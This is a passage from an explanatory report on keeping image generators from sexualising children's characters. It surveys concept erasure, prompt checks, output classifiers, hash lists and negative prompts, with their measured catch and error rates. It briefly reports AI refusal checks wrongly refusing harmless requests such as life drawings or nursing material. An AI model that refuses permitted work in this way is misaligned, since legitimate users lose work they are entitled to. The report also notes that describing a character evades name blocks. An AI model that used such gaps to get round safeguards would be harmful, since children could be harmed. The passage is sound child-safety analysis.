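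CoGFD's formula has a more specific weakness against unprompted sexualisation, because its second term rewards the model for treating the bear's name exactly as the original model did. If the name alone leads to an explicit picture 1.3% of the time, the formula tends to preserve that rate. It is designed for requests that mention both concepts, so it would mainly reduce the model's ability to make explicit pictures of the bear on request. To help the parent, a developer would also have to change the model's response to the name alone, for instance by retraining it on innocent pictures of the bear.

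Suppressing internal features might avoid this weakness, since the features for the combination could activate even when the prompt mentions only the bear. VisualErase might also avoid it, because it trains on what the picture shows. Neither approach has been tested on the combination of a character and sexual content.

### What survives and what breaks

Many erasure methods handle synonyms and descriptions poorly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model edited to forget the word "car" that still draws jeeps, because the edit doesn't connect the two words. According to *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), another cause is that the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so harmless words nearby can carry some of the erased word's meaning.

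Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this problem in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They used 13 erasure methods to try to remove dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each target, they tried prompts that named it, prompts that only described its usual surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack for a horse, and prompts for related things, such as a donkey. No method both removed the target from more than 90% of the pictures generated from prompts that named it and kept more than 80% of the original model's success with related things.

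STEREO, the most aggressive method, removed 99.8% of the named targets, and only 3.5% of the indirect prompts still produced them. But the model kept just 18% of its original success at producing related things. UCE removed 81% of the named targets and kept 89% of that success. TRuST was the best compromise, removing 94% and keeping 76%. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRuST can also erase combinations of concepts.

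Wang and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely, because related concepts occupy overlapping regions of the model's internal numbers. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Here γ bounds the average shift in the internal numbers for other concepts, κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with theirs, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target. L measures how sharply the model's output changes as the internal numbers change. With ε and L fixed, a target with three times the overlap has at least three times the minimum damage. The team estimated κ at 0.27 for castles, 0.82 for bears and 0.89 for dogs, and STEREO did more damage to related concepts as κ rose. The model kept 32% of its success with things related to castles, 14% with those related to bears, such as pandas and grizzlies,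 and 2% with those related to dogs.

The theorem depends on assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, which the team could check only for some prompts and methods. The team tested erasure only on objects, so the results may differ for characters or sexual content. If they do carry over, it would be hard to erase a cartoon bear without also affecting other bears.

Combinations could be even harder to erase. Every sexualised picture of a character is also a picture of the character, so the two regions should overlap heavily. Kim and colleagues' high scores seem to contradict this, but their main test used prompts that named both the object and the style. Wang and colleagues' limit applies to erasure that must also withstand indirect prompts, a much stricter requirement.

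*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that destroy a model's ability to produce a concept from those that only steer the model away from it. People can often recover erased concepts, so erasure, like data filtering, helps more with the parent's ordinary requests than with stopping someone determined to misuse an open-weight model.

### Older and current architectures

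Most of these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both released in 2022, and can't be assumed to hold for current generators. UCE's formula depends on cross-attention layers that process the text separately from the picture. FLUX, a newer open-weight generator, processes text and picture together in joint attention layers, so UCE's edit has no exact equivalent there.

The basic trade-off recurs. When Wang and colleagues applied ESD to FLUX to erase dogs, cats and castles, the model kept 36% to 41% of its success with related things and 95% to 99% with unrelated ones. ESD did less damage to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion from 2023, which kept 77% to 91% of its success with related things. These checks covered three targets and one method.

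Erasing the link in the text encoder may transfer more easily to other generators. Lee and colleagues retrain only the first block of the CLIP text encoder and judge the result by the encoder's final output. They report that the edited encoder also works in FLUX without further training. Editing the encoder can also remove associations that CLIP learned from its own captions, which an edit to the denoising network leaves in place. But the edit can't simply be moved to generators that use a general language model instead of CLIP.

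There is even less evidence on erasing combinations of concepts. Kim and colleagues describe only a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5. *HOSE* (2026), published in November, still mainly tests single concepts and warns that related concepts may interfere when a developer erases several at once. For autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, *EAR* (2025) found few erasure methods of any kind. A developer of a current generator therefore can't rely on the published rates and would have to measure again how much erasure removes and damages in that model, including for the characters that matter to its users.

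## How well do prompt checks and output classifiers work?

A company that hosts an image generator can check each request before the model runs, then use a separate model, called an output classifier, to check each picture before the user sees it. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, the two kinds of check together caught 96% of the forbidden pictures made by one version of its generator and 88% of those made by another. OpenAI gives no separate rate for minors or drawn characters, and there are good reasons to expect more mistakes with drawings than with photographs.

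### From request to picture

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a picture of the imaginary cartoon bear at a birthday party. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a system in which the chat model reads the request first and can refuse to start the image generator. If it goes ahead, classifiers check the prompt it passes on. Other classifiers check the finished picture for CSAM. A "reasoning monitor", a model OpenAI trained to apply its written content policies, determines whether the parent may see the picture.

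Some services also rewrite the request before passing it to the generator. DALL-E 3 did this partly to avoid copyrighted characters, so a parent who named the bear might have received a similar but more generic bear.

Uploaded pictures go through extra checks. OpenAI compares each upload with hashes of known abuse images, using software from Thorn. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them to NCMEC and bans the account. A Thorn classifier also checks uploads and generated pictures for abuse images that are not on any list. When the generator launched in March 2025, OpenAI did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an added check that evaluates an uploaded picture and the requested change together, which can catch a harmful edit even when the picture and the request each seem harmless on their own.

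Video needs more checks because a problem can appear in a few frames or only in the sound. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI scans frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene, according to the company's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

Human review usually comes after the automated checks. Staff at Runway, which makes a video generator, review everything the software flags and report the abuse material they confirm. The company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). OpenAI focuses its human review of Sora on the most harmful material (*Creating with Sora safely*).

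### What the checks catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the prompt check and the picture check. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have stopped. It tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing.

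| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

About 0.9% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode were forbidden and got past both checks. The checks look worse in thinking mode, but that mode made far fewer forbidden pictures to begin with because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

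The two checks missed the same pictures only slightly more often than chance would predict. In standard mode, the picture check missed 87 of the 685 pictures and the prompt check missed 156. If the misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both checks, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. Adding a second check therefore gives nearly as much protection as it would if the misses were unrelated.

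The combined rates overstate how much these checks protect a parent who makes a harmless request. The prompt check did well because the prompts were hostile. If a harmless request for the bear produces a sexualised picture, the prompt contains nothing to catch, and only the picture check can block the result. If the generator makes an explicit picture in 1.3% of requests for the bear, as in the earlier example, and the picture check catches 87.3% of those pictures, the parent would still see an explicit picture in about 0.17% of requests, or 1 in 600. This assumes that the check works as well on a cartoon bear as on OpenAI's test pictures, which nobody outside OpenAI can verify.

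ChatGPT Images 2.5 runs on two models, and OpenAI compared both with version 2.0 on a fixed set of hostile prompts. For sexual content, 0.52% and 1.04% of prompts led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen with the new models, compared with 2.07% with the older one. These percentages would match one, two and four pictures getting through in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in this measure was statistically significant, so the improvement could be due to chance.

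None of these figures is specific to children. OpenAI's table for Images 2.5 has nine categories, but none is specifically for minors or fictional characters. The company mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors" but gives no results from them. For Sora 2, OpenAI reports that its output checks blocked 96.0% of adult sexual content that didn't use a real person's likeness, and let through 96.2% of harmless videos in the same category. It applies stricter thresholds to videos involving minors, which should mean fewer misses and more false alarms, but it doesn't publish either rate.

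Google publishes less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) prohibits child abuse material and sexually explicit content and mentions safety filters. It reports scores for how well the model edits characters, but no error rates for the filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video model, lists deliberate misuse and failures during harmless use as separate concerns. Unprompted sexualisation would fall under the second, but this card also gives no rates.

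Kale and colleagues reported finding no evaluation of explicit content or child safety in Google's documents for Imagen 4. But Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* mentions tests for both, and for "over-sexualization", which is close to the parent's problem. It reports that Imagen 4 did as well as Imagen 3 or better in tests during development. Without Imagen 3's rate, a reader can't tell whether that is good.

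### Rewriting, negative prompts and blocked names

Luxi He and colleagues tested two safeguards that act before the image exists. They wanted to keep 50 copyrighted characters out of the output and did not test sexual content. In the first, the language model GPT-4 followed DALL-E 3's instructions and rewrote each character's name as a longer description of a more generic figure.

The second safeguard was a negative prompt, a text that lists what the picture should not show. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise once for the prompt and once for the negative prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

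prediction = ε(x, n) + w [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, n) ]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, n is the negative prompt, and w sets the strength. If the model predicts 0.5 for one number with the prompt and 0.3 with the negative prompt, and w is 3, the result is 0.3 + 3 × 0.2, or 0.9. This is further from the negative prompt's prediction than the prompt's own prediction is. The two predictions cancel out where they agree, so a negative prompt has little effect on features it doesn't describe.

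The team ran each version three times on the generator Playground v2.5. A vision model classified whether each character was recognisable and was right 82.5% of the time. A second score, from 0 to 1, measured whether the picture still showed what the user broadly wanted, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The negative prompts in this table contained the character's name and ten words associated with it.

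| Safeguard | Recognisable characters (of 50) | Match with the broad request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt only | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting only | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone left about 14 of the 50 characters recognisable, nearly half as many as with no safeguard. The rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the words that most often appear with the character's name in LAION's captions, averaging 0.67 of the top five, compared with 0.39 for those that worked. This fits the earlier evidence that generators learn characters from caption statistics, so a prompt that describes Mario well can still produce him without using his name.

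Combining the safeguards also worked on three other image generators, where the count fell from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. On a video generator, it fell only from 28 to 11. The negative prompt had to be specific, since the phrase "copyrighted character" alone made no difference. A real service would first have to work out which character the user meant. He and colleagues mostly assumed that it could, though they outline two ways to do it.

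These results suggest that simply blocking character names would work poorly. DALL-E 3 refused prompts that named certain characters, but descriptions sometimes still produced them. In Playground, descriptions without the name produced the character about four-fifths as often as the name did. A block on names would therefore refuse a parent who asks for a bear character by name, while someone else could still get the bear by describing it. It would also block prompts about real people who share a character's name, such as Anna. Blocking a name only when it appears with a sexual word would allow the parent's request, but it couldn't stop the model from producing a sexualised picture that the parent never asked for.

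The experiment suggests another use for negative prompts, for parents who want the character without sexual content rather than studios that want the character removed. When a request names or describes a children's character, the service could put sexual content in the negative prompt instead of the name. This might make unprompted sexualisation rarer without refusing any requests, but He and colleagues did not test it. The method may not carry over directly to every current system. GPT-4o's image generator, for example, is autoregressive and doesn't remove noise in steps as DALL-E does, so a developer would have to adapt the method and test it again.

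### Why drawings are hard to classify

A safety classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled. If most of those pictures are photographs, the classifier may rely on skin texture, lighting and realistic proportions, which may all be missing from a drawing.

Age is also a problem for output classifiers, as it is for training-data filters, because a drawn character may have no true age. Some countries' laws on drawings depend on the impression a figure gives, which isn't a specific number of years either.

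Nudity is also a poor guide to whether a cartoon is sexual, because many animal characters wear no trousers, or nothing at all, in their official films. A classifier that treated this as nudity would flag ordinary pictures of these characters, and one that had learned to ignore it might miss sexual fan art of them. A pose, an expression or an added detail of anatomy may make such a drawing sexual, and each takes only a few lines to draw.

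One of OpenAI's classifiers is designed to detect only photorealistic people. It sorts uploads into those with a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or no photorealistic person, so a drawn schoolgirl belongs in the last group. OpenAI used this classifier to enforce the ban on editing pictures of children. OpenAI has another classifier to block sexual pictures of minors and does not describe it as limited to photographs, but reports no accuracy for it.

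The test of the photorealism classifier used close to 4,000 pictures of children and adults, of which 2,033 were photorealistic. The classifier recognised 99% of those as photorealistic people, and 90.5% of the pictures it put in that group belonged there. These figures imply that it wrongly included about 210 of the roughly 1,950 other pictures, or 11%. It therefore mistook drawings and other unrealistic pictures for photographs at about ten times the rate of the opposite mistake. The error is harmless here because it only makes the rules stricter. But it shows that software can't always distinguish the two styles, so a service with different rules for photographs and drawings will sometimes apply the wrong ones.

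When Wolfe and colleagues manually checked AI-made pictures, they found that the automatic classifier had missed more than a third of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures of young women that the first researcher judged to be sexualised. This may be partly because VQGAN-CLIP's pictures were often distorted and looked little like photographs. The people in them were not franchise characters, though, and today's reasoning monitors are far more capable than that older classifier.

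To compare how well a classifier works on photographs and drawings, a developer could run it on matched sets of both and report its misses and false alarms for each. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* scores the quality of cartoon, anime and fantasy pictures separately from portraits and photorealistic ones, and a developer could divide safety results in the same way. Google tested ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier that it publishes for other developers, partly on synthetic pictures (Google's *ShieldGemma model card*). Synthetic pictures match a generator's output better than web photographs do, but they can be as realistic as photographs, so such a test covers drawings only if the developer includes them.

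### Why a list of known images can't catch new ones

Hash matching is the most reliable of these checks for pictures on its list. An expert has already judged each one, so a match needs little interpretation. Many systems use hashes that barely change when someone resizes or recompresses a file, so they can recognise altered copies too.

A newly generated picture isn't on the IWF's list of known abuse images, because no analyst has seen it. A longer list wouldn't help, since a diffusion model starts each picture from fresh random noise and the same prompt normally gives a different result each time. The list can stop someone from uploading a known abuse image to a generator, and it can stop a generated image from spreading once analysts have found and added it. A service needs a classifier or a person to catch a new picture, so Runway and OpenAI both use a classifier for unknown material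 alongside the list.

### A million pictures

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. Suppose a service makes a million pictures, 1,000 of which break its rules. If its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 950 pictures correctly and 19,980 wrongly.

- It catches 950 of the 1,000 forbidden pictures and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless pictures, which is 19,980.
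- It flags 20,930 pictures in all, and only 950 of them, about 4.5%, break the rules.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = r p / [ r p + f (1 − p) ]

where p is the share of pictures that break the rules, r is the share of those that the classifier catches (its recall), and f is the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags. When p is small, f matters more than r. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would lift the precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

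The same effect applies to published accuracy figures. In OpenAI's test of its photorealism classifier, 80% of the pictures labelled as photorealistic children were correctly labelled, but such pictures made up about 28% of the test set. The results imply that the classifier gave that label to about 9% of the other pictures. If only 1% of real uploads showed a photorealistic child and the error rates stayed the same, about 9% of the pictures given that label would be correctly labelled. OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so many of the errors were probably young-looking adults, and the real figure depends on what people upload.

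A second classifier could remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep about 902 of the real violations and only 400 false alarms from the 20,930 flagged pictures. Precision would rise to 69%, but the system would miss about 98 forbidden pictures instead of 50. People could review the flagged pictures instead, which would take 58 hours at ten seconds a picture. If the pictures might show child abuse, few people should do that much reviewing alone.

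### What the two kinds of error cost

The harm from a missed picture depends on whom it shows and who sees it. A picture of a real child can do harm for years as copies spread, while with the cartoon bear the main worry is that a six-year-old may be looking at the screen. A miss also matters more if the user wanted the picture and can keep trying, so a company needs to monitor accounts as well as pictures.

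The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the company does next. If it withholds the picture and the parent can try again, the false alarm is a small annoyance. A wrongful ban or a report to the authorities is much more serious. Amazon's software made a million reports about its training data without anyone checking them first, and almost all were false alarms. Runway avoids this by reviewing every flag by hand, which is easier for a company that ends up with 516 reports a year.

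Stricter checks also refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI measured this with prompts that outside testers had written to probe GPT-4o's image generator. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other checks, cut the rate of unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrongly refused requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. The chat model's refusals made little difference with prompts that imitated ordinary use, where unsafe output fell from 7.1% to 6.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. The testers' harmless prompts were probably close to what the rules prohibit, as a request for a life drawing or a breastfeeding leaflet would be. An average over all users can hide that most wrongful refusals fall on a few groups, such as art students and nurses.

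These considerations suggest that checks should be stricter for some requests than for others. A check on a picture of a children's character can be very strict about sexual content, because hardly any parent, teacher or baker wants it, and wrongly withholding a party picture does little harm. Applying the same setting to every picture would inconvenience artists and doctors. To apply a stricter setting, though, the service must first recognise the character, and in He and colleagues' test even a capable model made mistakes on about one picture in six.

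### Models that run without the checks

Prompt checks and output classifiers are separate programs that a company runs alongside its generator. They protect users of that company's service, but coverage can vary even there. In January 2026, Grok's safeguards were much stronger on X than in its own app and website (AI Forensics, *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

People can run an open-weight model outside the company's servers, and whoever runs it decides whether to add prompt checks or output classifiers. The developer can't see their requests, review flagged pictures, close an account or correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded.

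Developers of such models therefore rely more on safeguards built into the model. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes FLUX, describes working with the IWF to remove known abuse images from its training data, then training the model further to suppress certain concepts. These safeguards remain in place when the weights are copied, but further training can weaken them, as Creţu and colleagues found for filtered data.

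A published classifier such as ShieldGemma 2 helps the many people who run open-weight models and don't want to misuse them. A small company that builds a colouring-book app on an open-weight model can use the classifier to check the app's output without developing its own. It has good reason to, because it answers to the parents. But parents usually can't tell whether an app has such a check, or whether anyone has tested it on children's characters.
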